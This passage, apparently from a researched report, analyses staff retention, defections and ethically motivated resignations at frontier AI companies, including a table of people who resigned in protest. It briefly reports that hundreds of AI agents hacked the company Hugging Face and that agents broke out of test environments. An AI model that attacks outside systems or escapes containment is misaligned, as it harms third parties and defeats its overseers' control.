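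Paying safety staff the same total entirely in cash would remove much of their conflict of interest. But if they gave up their stock without being compensated for it, safety roles would pay far less than capabilities roles, and researchers who care about both safety and money would have a reason to choose capabilities work. Refusing stock can also make a warning more believable. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before any of his stock would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation.

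Finally, people might take Carlsmith's decision as a sign that Anthropic is safe. He partly accepts that interpretation, since he feels more comfortable there than he would at some competitors. He tried to limit the effect by writing that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing or contributing to human extinction, and that he didn't endorse everything it had done. But far more people will probably hear that a well-known critic of AI development joined the company than will read his reservations.

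### Working on AI without a plan for safety

Some people reject all such compromises because nobody has a plan for making superintelligence safe. An adviser in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* compared AI companies to firms pulling an asteroid towards Earth in the hope of making a profit. The adviser thought it wrong to publish advances or do anything else that draws more people and money into the race. But the adviser still accepted working in AI if the employer kept its research secret and did not advance the frontier.

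Both sides largely agree that there is no plan for superintelligence. Nolan reports that Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic did not yet have one and was not clearly on track to get one. Carlsmith's best idea is to use less powerful AI systems to do the missing research quickly, but he considers it nowhere near good enough. The two sides disagree about whether safety researchers at the companies make a solution more likely or just make it easier for the companies to continue without one.

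A critic who tells every engineer to refuse these jobs argues that most of the companies' safety work solves short-term problems and gives the companies an excuse to build bigger models. He also doubts that a new employee could sound the alarm at the right moment, because companies keep their most sensitive information for senior staff and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. He adds that anyone good enough to get the job could do good research elsewhere. Such a person might well have the ability, but outside organisations have few openings and too few people to supervise new staff.

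Defenders of joining reply that a company can't use what outsiders discover without people who understand alignment. One argued that if the companies have even a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, raising it to 20.01 per cent would be an extraordinary achievement for one person. But someone who joins also has to count the time she takes away from everyone else by speeding up the company. If her safety research raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.01 percentage points and the speed-up lowers it by 0.02 points, she has made things worse, and nobody knows how to measure either effect.

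The critique of Anthropic asks employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. Doing so at least makes it harder to relax those conditions later without noticing. Carlsmith names one situation that would test the company, a time when it ought to drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. If he came to think that joining had been a mistake, he hopes he would admit it and leave, but he expects he is more likely to leave for a better opportunity elsewhere.

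## What moves between AI companies show

Few people who change AI companies explain their reasons as fully as Carlsmith did. Job histories show where thousands of others went, and journalists often read the pattern as a judgement on the companies. People give up more to change jobs than to answer a survey, but pay, shares, computing power and colleagues usually change along with the employer's ethics, and a job history doesn't show which of these mattered.

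### SignalFire's figures

The most widely quoted figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which measured the share of employees still at the same company two years after joining. The share was 80 per cent at Anthropic, 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

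SignalFire took the retention figures from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not keep up to date. The figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025). Anthropic was very small then, so its lead over Google DeepMind may mean little. If Anthropic hired 200 people in that period, four more departures would have eliminated its lead.

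Meta's figure is even harder to compare with the others. LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI staff separately, so the 64 per cent covers the whole company, including people who sell advertising. Meta also cut more than 20,000 jobs in late 2022 and 2023, and a LinkedIn profile rarely shows whether someone resigned or lost their job.

Employers can also raise retention by paying people to stay or making it hard to leave. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported that Google DeepMind was holding some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to 12 months, during which they received their normal salaries without working. These researchers might still list Google DeepMind as their employer. OpenAI had reportedly offered staff retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and extra equity worth $20 million or more, to stop them joining Safe Superintelligence, a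 start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

SignalFire has not updated these retention rates and ratios. The next edition of its report, SignalFire (2026), omits them and describes how the staffing of frontier AI companies has come to resemble that of large technology firms. The Decoder's *Google keeps losing top AI researchers to rivals* still quoted the 11 to 1 ratio in June 2026 to help explain that month's departures, although the data came from 2023 and 2024.

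### Lopsided ratios without any preference

SignalFire does not explain whether it adjusted its ratios for company size, which can skew them. If 2 per cent of staff at a company of 3,000 move to a company of 1,000, and 2 per cent of the smaller company's staff move the other way, 60 people go in one direction and 20 in the other. The ratio is 3 to 1, even though people at both companies were equally likely to switch.

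The smaller company can hire 60 people only if it has vacancies, and a fast-growing company has many. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 staff and each lose 100 in a year. One stays the same size, so it hires 100 people. The other doubles in size, so it hires 1,100. If people who leave go wherever there is a vacancy, the growing company will gain 11 people from its rival for every one it loses to that rival.

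Actual growth rates give a rough idea of how much of SignalFire's ratios this could explain. Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. According to its figures, research and engineering staff have grown since 2022 by about 152 per cent a year at Anthropic, 97 per cent at OpenAI and 27 per cent at Google DeepMind (first reported in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

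If each company lost a tenth of its staff every year, then for every 100 employees Anthropic would have hired 162 people, OpenAI 107 and Google DeepMind 37. If workers had no preference between employers, about 4.4 people would have moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way, and about 1.5 from OpenAI to Anthropic. Company size doesn't affect these ratios, because a bigger company has both more people who might leave and more vacancies to fill. The growth rates and the observed ratios cover different years, so the comparison is loose, but growth could plausibly account for a good part of the observed ratio with Google DeepMind and much less of the one with OpenAI.

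Friendship may account for some of the rest. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they thought OpenAI was expanding its technology without enough safeguards. They already knew whom they wanted to recruit from OpenAI, and each person who followed them also had friends at OpenAI. The moves may therefore have started because of ethics and continued because of friendship, and a ratio measured years later can't separate the two effects.

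Anthropic's shares have also risen sharply in value. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) calculates that an employee who received $100,000 of stock in 2023 had about $23 million on paper by August 2026, before accounting for dilution and limits on selling. Even people who joined in late 2025 had seen their stock rise fivefold. Nobody could be sure of these gains in advance, so they can't fully explain why someone joined in 2023. By 2026, though, the stock gave even engineers with no interest in Anthropic's principles an obvious reason to apply.

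SignalFire attributes the ratios to Anthropic's status as the "hot new startup", the autonomy it gave researchers and engineers' liking for its model, Claude, but doesn't mention safety. Nolan's 2025 article adds that Anthropic's commitment to safety seems to have attracted some engineers, and names Jan Leike, who criticised OpenAI's priorities when he left for Anthropic in 2024. This one well-known case shows that the motive exists, but is little evidence of how many of the others who moved shared it.

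### More recent figures and academic studies

Zeki also compared the number of people each company hired with the number it lost.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 |

Google DeepMind's second figure is for the third quarter of 2026, and the others are for 2025. Google DeepMind's figure was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Growth raises these numbers even more directly than it raises SignalFire's ratios. In the example of the two equal companies, the same number of people left each, but the one that doubled made 11 hires for each departure and the other made one.

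According to Zeki's data, 25 per cent of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Concern about catastrophic risk was probably not the main reason people left, because Meta attracted almost as many of them as Anthropic despite having an F for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's index. Some people may still have chosen Anthropic for its caution while others chose Meta for its pay.

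Academic researchers have mapped moves between companies on a much larger scale, but have not tried to explain individual choices. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) used about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 and identified roughly 1.2 million AI workers by searching job titles and descriptions for AI-related skills. This method could miss some frontier researchers, because several AI companies call them only "member of technical staff". The study also links two firms if one has hired at least one AI worker from the other within five years, which helps trace how knowledge spreads but doesn't show how many more workers moved one way than the other.

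*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) maps moves in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022, and finds that a firm's position in the network helps predict its later market value. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) focuses on the frontier and finds that OpenAI is both the starting point and the destination of more moves than any other organisation. A departure from OpenAI is therefore hard to read as a rejection of the company, since so many people have also joined it, including some who had left before.

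### Meta's offers in 2025

In June 2025 Meta began recruiting for a new team to build superintelligence, led by Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. The campaign was a kind of natural experiment, because Meta suddenly offered a small group of researchers far more money while their jobs, colleagues and moral views stayed the same, and outsiders could see who still refused.

The size of the offers is uncertain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said many of the reported numbers were inaccurate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The largest reported offers went to staff at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025), citing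 Wired, put them at $200 million to more than $1 billion over several years and reported that nobody had accepted. Meta replied that it had approached only a handful of people there, that only one offer was sizeable, and that the details were wrong.

Much of the evidence that employees at other companies refused offers comes from chief executives, who had good reason to make their staff sound loyal. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that several employees had turned Meta down and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. His claim is hard to disprove because he could decide afterwards who the best people were. Jackson reports that at least two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, left Anthropic for Meta.

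People who refused Meta's offers, or reporters writing about them, gave several reasons. At Thinking Machines, the reasons included a wish for autonomy, doubts about Meta's plans and criticism of Wang's lack of experience in AI research, according to Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s AI Start-Up TML's Researchers Reject Meta’s $1 Billion Job Offer*. The Wall Street Journal's *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* described researchers' devotion to particular leaders and their ties to colleagues. Amodei argued that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which money could not buy. Of these reasons, mission comes closest to an ethical one, but it can mean wanting to make AI safe or wanting to be the first to build something astonishing.

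A refusal shows that everything else about a person's present job, taken together, is worth more to her than the extra pay, but not how much any single part is worth. One part is expected share gains, which can make refusal the selfish choice. If a researcher holds $10 million of stock and expects it to rise fivefold, staying is worth $50 million to her, and she'll turn down $30 million in cash whatever she thinks of Meta's ethics.

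Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to pay one engineer ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. In Fortune (2025) he suggested that this helped Anthropic through "selection effects", because Meta hired people who cared less about a mission. Schneider and colleagues found this kind of sorting in their laboratory markets, and it may well have happened here. But it depends on the company with the mission paying less than its rivals, and Anthropic's share price has since made that less true. In the summer of 2026 a source told Axios that Amodei was worried about new recruits coming for the money rather than the mission.

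### How many of Meta's recruits left

Some recruits left Meta almost at once. Meta confirmed in August 2025 that Ethan Knight had quit the core team within weeks of joining. Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal left at about the same time, but they belonged to the larger superintelligence division. The Decoder (2025) regarded this distinction between the core team and the division as public relations. The Financial Times reported that Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, threatened to return to OpenAI and signed the paperwork to do so.

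Business Insider had counted at least eight departures from the division by then, according to Gizmodo. But some of those people had worked at Meta for years before moving to OpenAI, so the eight were not all recent hires. There seems to be no complete public record of how many of Meta's 2025 hires are still there.

The best-paid recruits do not always explain their moves either. Andrew Tulloch, who had joined Meta from Thinking Machines and was reportedly among the highest-paid employees in the industry, decided to leave in September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that Tulloch had waited until Meta launched its Muse models and that his reasons for leaving were unclear.

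Some departures are the employer's decision. In June 2026 Meta hired a team from Virtue AI, a start-up that made security tools for AI systems, and about four months later it let them go. A Meta spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, that the arrangement had not worked out as planned. He blamed "clashing work styles", according to Asianet Newsable's *META Parts Ways With Virtue AI Hires*. Someone counting moves from LinkedIn could easily see several safety specialists leaving Meta in the same month and suspect a protest.

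### Departures from Thinking Machines

The staff of Thinking Machines became known for refusing Meta's money in the summer of 2025, but several soon left. Co-founder Tulloch had gone to Meta by October, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*. In January 2026, two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI along with the researcher Sam Schoenholz. Renbarger and Weber (2026), in *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, suggested that Zoph and Metz might have preferred the security of a more mature company.

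Tech Times' *Meta Raids $12B AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) reported that Meta had hired at least seven members of the founding team by April. It is unclear whether any of the seven had turned Meta down the year before. If any had, their refusal was evidently not a permanent moral objection, and they may have been waiting for a better offer or have lost faith in the start-up. Thinking Machines, which had grown to about 130 people, was also hiring from Meta. Soumith Chintala, a prominent Meta engineer, replaced Zoph as its technology chief.

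In July a fourth co-founder, Lilian Weng, left. She said the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on using AI to improve AI. Metz moved again in August, this time to Meta (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). He had worked for three rival companies within eight months. Someone with moral limits could still make all these moves, as long as none of the three employers crossed them.

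### Departures from Google DeepMind

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced two days later that he was moving to Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him. In August Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other senior researchers to start a company called Discovery Loop. By then, 13 of the 29 people who wrote the AlphaFold2 paper had left Google.

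In *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026), current and former staff gave reasons for departures including large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they listed. Engineers also complained of falling behind on tests of coding ability. People who leave because they think their company is losing are unlikely to be objecting to the race itself.

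Computing power seems to have mattered in at least one case. Love, Mascarenhas and Metz reported in *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic* that Google had shifted computing power from one of Shazeer's projects to a team in London shortly before he announced his move. Their sources said that similar disputes had led other employees to leave.

Other researchers disliked how their work had changed. Google DeepMind had introduced a stricter review of publications and a six-month delay for some sensitive papers, and put more effort into Gemini as a product. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This complaint is about the employer's purpose. Some of those who made it may also have worried about the effects of releasing products quickly,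 but none was reported to have mentioned harm to anyone.

Public farewells add little evidence about why people leave. *After top AI exits, Google parent Alphabet stock tumbles*, in The Indian Express, quotes Jumper's farewell, in which he thanked his colleagues and called Google DeepMind "a special place". He may have had no objection to Google, or he may have left one out to avoid offending people he would meet again.

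Some accounts of how top researchers choose employers include ethics. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists money, computing power, a company's prospects of leading the field and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly, though it notes that opinions about responsibility vary. Some researchers told Axios they expected AI systems to take over more of their work and reduce their bargaining power, which may have made money more urgent. One prominent move can also prompt others. When friends follow a researcher, their moves look the same in the data whether that researcher left on principle or for stock.

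### Data that could isolate ethics

The best evidence would come from people who held offers from two companies at the same time. Suppose 100 researchers have offers from Anthropic and a rival with similar pay, shares and computing power, and 70 choose Anthropic. They might have chosen it for its ethics or for the people who work there. Now suppose half of the 100 had said, before either company approached them, that they worried about catastrophic risk. If 85 per cent of the worried half and 55 per cent of the others chose Anthropic, that would be much better evidence that the worry affected the choice, although worried people may also have more friends at Anthropic, which could explain some of the gap.

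Companies and recruiters hold some of this information, but they rarely publish more than a flattering summary. For example, a later SignalFire article reports that 95 per cent of people offered a job at Anthropic accept it. That figure excludes anyone who objected to the company strongly enough not to apply.

Scandals are another way to test whether ethics affects job choices, because a scandal can change a company's moral reputation without immediately changing its salaries. Suppose 2 per cent of a company's researchers leave in the six months before a scandal and 5 per cent in the six months after. If departures from similar companies rise from 2 to 4 per cent over the same period, only one percentage point of the increase can be attributed to the scandal. Comparing people within the company would be more convincing. If, after a new weapons contract, people who had already signed a letter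 against military AI left at a higher rate than teammates on the same pay who had not signed, their objection would be the most likely reason.

Many scandals also have financial consequences. OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 threatened the company's value as well as its reputation, so employees who left that month could have been acting on financial or ethical concerns. Google's decision in February 2025 to drop its promise not to build AI for weapons would be a better test of whether people leave over ethics, since it had no obvious effect on what most of its researchers earned.

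No published study of frontier AI companies seems to have used either method. Krueger and colleagues came closest, using Swedish data, but they measured how pay changed after bad publicity, not who left. A similar study of AI companies would have to follow people for a year or more, because a researcher who decides during a scandal to leave may wait for shares to vest and then sit out a non-compete before listing a new employer on LinkedIn.

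## Researchers who resigned over their employer's conduct

Job histories rarely show why people changed employers, but some people who resigned from AI companies have publicly explained their moral objections. Most objected to the race to build ever more powerful AI, and a few to military contracts or advertising. They are a tiny and unusual part of the workforce, so their accounts are better evidence of what can lead someone to resign than of how often people resign for these reasons.

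### Documented cases

The table lists people who left by choice and stated a moral objection to their employer or to the AI industry. It leaves out Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever because neither blamed safety problems when announcing their departures from OpenAI in 2024. It also leaves out two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI who quit in February 2026, because CNN (2026) could not establish why they left.

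The entries follow people's own words where possible, including Sharma's *Why I Left Anthropic*, Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) and Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). News reports are less reliable. For example, Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'* wrongly attributes Jacob Coxon's career and some of his best-known phrases to Joe Benton. The main sources for the older cases are Fortune (2024) and the Uruguayan newspaper El Observador.

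| Person | Role | Employer | Left | Stated objection | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | Executives and researchers | OpenAI | 2020–21 | Safety was not the priority | Founded Anthropic |
| Jan Leike | Co-led a safety team | OpenAI | May 2024 | Products came before safety | Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma | Led Safeguards Research team | Anthropic | February 2026 | Constant pressure to set aside what matters most | None arranged |
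| Zoë Hitzig | Researcher | OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising could lead to manipulation of users | Not reported |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | Led hardware and robotics | OpenAI | March 2026 | Pentagon agreement | Not reported |
| Alex Turner | Research scientist | Google DeepMind | Mid-2026 | Pentagon agreement | None arranged |
| Josh Engels | Safety researcher | Google DeepMind | August 2026 | Companies are pursuing superintelligence without knowing how to make it safe | METR |
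| Joe Benton | Managed a safety team | Anthropic | August 2026 | Every frontier company spends too little on safety | METR |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Led a research infrastructure team | Anthropic | About August 2026 | Anthropic may be making the world worse | Not reported |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher | Anthropic | September 2026 | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI acts responsibly | None arranged |
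| Bilal Chughtai | Safety researcher | Google DeepMind | By September 2026 | AI is advancing faster than the means to control it | Helping others reduce catastrophic risk; employer not named |

El Observador lists seven more people who left OpenAI in 2024 with similar complaints. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign the company's exit agreement, had lost confidence that its leaders would behave responsibly as they approached artificial general intelligence. Todor Markov thought OpenAI's founding charter could become a smokescreen and do nothing to restrain commercial decisions. Richard Ngo found it hard to trust that his work there would benefit the world.

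The American Bazaar reports that Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI after growing frustrated that the company seemed more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use.

### Kalinowski and the Pentagon agreements

Kalinowski objected to particular uses of OpenAI's technology, a concern someone could share without believing that AI threatens humanity's survival. On 27 February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Kalinowski resigned on 7 March. According to El Observador, she wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and lethal weapons that act without human authorisation, were limits that had deserved more deliberation.

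She objected partly to how OpenAI had reached its decision, and her objection was much narrower than a pacifist's. A spokesperson confirmed her departure. OpenAI maintained that its agreement protected the same two limits as Anthropic's, though Turner notes that some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

Turner had a similar objection at Google DeepMind but spent months trying to persuade the company's leaders before he resigned. He began in January, after officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department. He emailed the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, but none replied. As the Pentagon began pressing AI companies for unrestricted deals, he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, passed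 it to senior policy staff, but Turner heard nothing more before Google signed its deal.

Turner says that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal, and that the one it signed had even weaker restrictions than OpenAI's. He describes private conversations only in outline and acknowledges that readers can't verify those descriptions. He describes his own actions in much more detail, showing that he resigned after he had run out of other ideas.

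### Coxon's departure from two companies

Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). He had spent most of his three-year career at OpenAI, where he was a core contributor to GPT-4o. He resigned from Anthropic after four months. A week earlier, he had switched from pretraining to safety research, but the change did not relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom".

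He believed, Nolan reports, that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but had convinced themselves that they had to develop the technology first because nobody else would be as responsible.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because he believed that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. He resigned mostly over a prediction about the race, which outsiders can't check as they could a claim that Anthropic had skipped a particular test.

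Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions from the Associated Press (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Coxon gave up his Anthropic stock but still has equity in OpenAI, so he might gain if Anthropic's reputation suffers. That is unlikely to be his motive, because he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly.

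Jacob Coxon said he was leaving the industry and had no job arranged. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) reports that he was considering independent commentary on AI's future, or work for an auditor or a transparency agency. Few people who resign can count on the sudden fame that, the article suggests, had given him more choices than he had a week earlier.

### Benton and Engels at METR

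Benton and Engels both worked on safety, and neither accused his own employer of a particular wrong. Benton wrote that Anthropic had partly through luck avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's, in which hundreds of agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He wanted political limits on the pace of AI development but thought they would never come while the public couldn't see what was happening inside the companies. He joined METR partly to show that independent checks are possible.

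He also said the public should demand measures such as disclosure of companies' progress towards AI systems that improve themselves, and stricter reporting of incidents and near-misses. He thinks even holding progress at its present speed could be a win. Companies that agreed to slow down would currently risk breaking competition law, so he thinks they need legal protection as well as political pressure.

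Engels had enjoyed his work at Google DeepMind and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). At METR he planned to study how models become misaligned during training and whether existing safeguards are good enough, as Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reports.

His decision is unusually informative because he had real alternatives. He could have stayed at Google or joined either of two rivals, but he chose METR, the only one of the four with no shares to offer. He said he did so because the stakes were so high. METR also offered him research he wanted to do, so it is unclear from his choice how much of the attraction was moral.

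Engels and Benton both left in late August, before Coxon resigned on 8 September, and explained themselves afterwards. Reports that Engels left just days after Coxon's warning made it look as if Coxon had started a wave of resignations. Benton had meant to write about his decision eventually, but Coxon's post made him want to say more at once.

### Where people went

Of the ten people named in the table, one joined a rival company and two joined a nonprofit. Three left with nothing arranged. One of them was Turner, according to a reader's comment on *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Chughtai announced a new role without naming the employer, and there is no report of what the other three did next. Only Anthropic's founders responded by starting their own company, and nobody in the table is known to have taken a government job.

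In 2024, Leike and Markov could object to OpenAI and move to Anthropic, which competed for the same staff and could offer shares and comparable computing power. By the autumn of 2026, the people leaving over catastrophic risk mostly objected to the AI race itself. That ruled out every company taking part and left them with a few small organisations. Engels said that METR was not enough and that more groups should hold AI companies to account.

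Benton probably found the move easier because he had managed a team, and safety nonprofits are short of supervisors. A junior engineer with the same objection would have had a much harder search.

The people who objected to military contracts found different employers acceptable. Anthropic had refused to drop the two limits that concerned Kalinowski, so she might have found it acceptable. Another reader of Turner's essay mentions that OpenAI's safety team tried to recruit him, but OpenAI had signed a Pentagon agreement too.

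Someone who leaves without other work arranged also needs savings. The same reader thought that if a large AI safety organisation paid for Turner's next project, it would reassure people in his position who were less financially prepared. Axios pointed out that other researchers who had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. People who could afford to leave therefore probably make up a larger share of the table than of everyone who wanted to leave.

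### Why Anthropic lost staff on ethical grounds

People who left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic, which later hired others who had left for the same reason. In 2026 at least four people left Anthropic with moral objections. El Observador counts Sharma as the first. The Polish broadcaster RMF24, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes Coxon as one of the first to leave over the risks of AI.

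Sharma's case is the least clear. He wrote that the organisation constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", but gave no example and said the same was true of himself and of society. The danger he described came from several connected crises, not just AI. He also felt he had achieved what he came to do, and hoped to study poetry and do more coaching and community work. He had set out some of his concerns in internal documents, which he could not share because of confidentiality agreements.

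Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work, and that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards. The second point was a fair correction to some of the coverage, but Anthropic did not address what he had written.

Zarkesh makes a much more specific criticism, that believing Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good makes keeping it ahead look like a moral duty. Each compromise then becomes easier to defend. In Zarkesh's account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh also argues that the belief gives staff a reason to think badly of competitors, because trusting OpenAI more would make Anthropic's own haste harder to justify.

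In the letter, Zarkesh also praises Anthropic for letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. Zarkesh still finds it hard to justify the company's overall effect on the world, because it has pressured OpenAI and Google to speed up and its hawkish views of rivals and China have hampered cooperation.

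These departures might mean that Anthropic's conduct got worse. They could also have happened because it hired people who are more likely to object. Suppose two companies with 1,000 staff each sign the same disputed contract. At the first, 300 people object strongly, and at the second only 50 do. If one objector in 50 resigns publicly, the first company has six protest resignations and the second has one, although they behaved identically. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic employees. If so, it should expect more protest resignations than a company whose staff care less. Both explanations may be true, and counting resignations can't separate them.

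Other people left Anthropic at about the same time as Sharma without making a moral complaint. VKTR reports that two of them wanted to start something new and that a third, the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro, joined OpenAI. A METR researcher also left for OpenAI in 2026 to study how close AI is to improving itself, which he thought he could do better from inside the company. He said his work could easily turn out to be harmful and drafted a list of conditions under which he should quit. Some people who replied to his announcement urged him to quit anyway.

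### Colleagues who shared the concern but stayed

Evan Hubinger managed Benton at Anthropic. Both think AI could kill everyone, yet Benton left and Hubinger stayed. When Coxon resigned, Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger and added that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, interprets the exchange as a disagreement over the argument that if a careful company stops alone, the lead passes to whoever worries least. In this reading, Coxon did not think the argument was a good enough reason to keep working, but Hubinger did. Stanciuc is inferring Hubinger's view, because his reply did not explain why he stayed.

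Benton says many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped by the same argument, because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Samuel Marks, who also stayed at Anthropic, thought researchers still had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge those systems towards better behaviour.

Some staff sounded at least as worried while still working at OpenAI. Free Press Journal reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors the company's AI agents, put the risk of human extinction at 70 per cent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. According to RMF24, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences of continued rapid progress, and called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention.

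Researchers' views on how dangerous AI is therefore do little to predict whether they will resign. The decision may depend more on what they think they achieve by staying, which outsiders can rarely observe.

### What the resignations cannot show

The ten people in the table and the seven others who left OpenAI in 2024 make a total of 17. Even over more than two years, that is fewer than one for every 1,000 researchers and engineers in Zeki Data's figures. About 80 times as many people at frontier companies signed the July 2026 letter in favour of slowing AI development.

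Even the public cases are hard to count. El Observador called Coxon's departure the twelfth since Anthropic's creation, counting the founders as one departure, but its list omits Hitzig and Turner, who both explained their resignations before Coxon did.

People who leave quietly are even harder to find. A fifth of Anthropic's early recruits in SignalFire's data left within two years, yet El Observador's list contains no protest resignation from the company before 2026. Those who left earlier may have had no moral objection, or may not have voiced one. Benton, Engels and Zarkesh had all left by about the end of August 2026, but a list made on 7 September would probably have included none of them.

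Employees who stay and say little leave even less evidence of whether they considered resigning. When Turner urged Google to stand with Anthropic against the Pentagon, more than 125 colleagues reacted to his message with a heart. Some may have seriously considered leaving, and others may have soon forgotten the message.

People's explanations for resigning can also change after they leave. Zarkesh left only "in part" over doubts about Anthropic, but became more convinced of them over the next three months, after hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, safety researchers and journalists. Zarkesh says they recognized the extent of their own motivated reasoning only after leaving, which is a reason to doubt what current employees say about their company. The November letter therefore partly reflects what Zarkesh came to think after August.

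Public attention is a poor guide to how serious an objection is. Coxon's post received more than 115 million views within about a day, although he acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believed. He attributed the reaction to AI agents having recently broken out of several test environments.

Observers can also read a moral motive into a departure that may not have had one. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. He stayed when Google signed its Pentagon agreement and left in August to start a company. Turner then updated his essay to say that Dean had honoured the pledge, but admitted that no public information connected the departure to the agreement. According to the report Turner quoted, Dean's team wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up.

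## How the threat of leaving changes what employers do

Most people who object to their employer's conduct speak up without resigning. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it by complaining "voice". Managers take a complaint more seriously if the person making it might leave. But if leaving is very easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and fewer people remain to complain.

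### When a complaint carries weight

A complaint puts pressure on an employer that believes the person could leave and would be hard to replace. Let *p* be how much ignoring the complaint raises the chance that she leaves, *L* what her departure would cost the company, and *C* what it would cost to do as she asks. A company that cares only about money gives way if

*p* × *L* > *C*

The figures below are invented.

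| Employee | Added chance of leaving | Cost of losing her | Most the company would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher | 20% | $10 million | $2 million |
| Senior researcher whose visa depends on the company | 2% | $10 million | $200,000 |
| Junior engineer | 20% | $100,000 | $20,000 |

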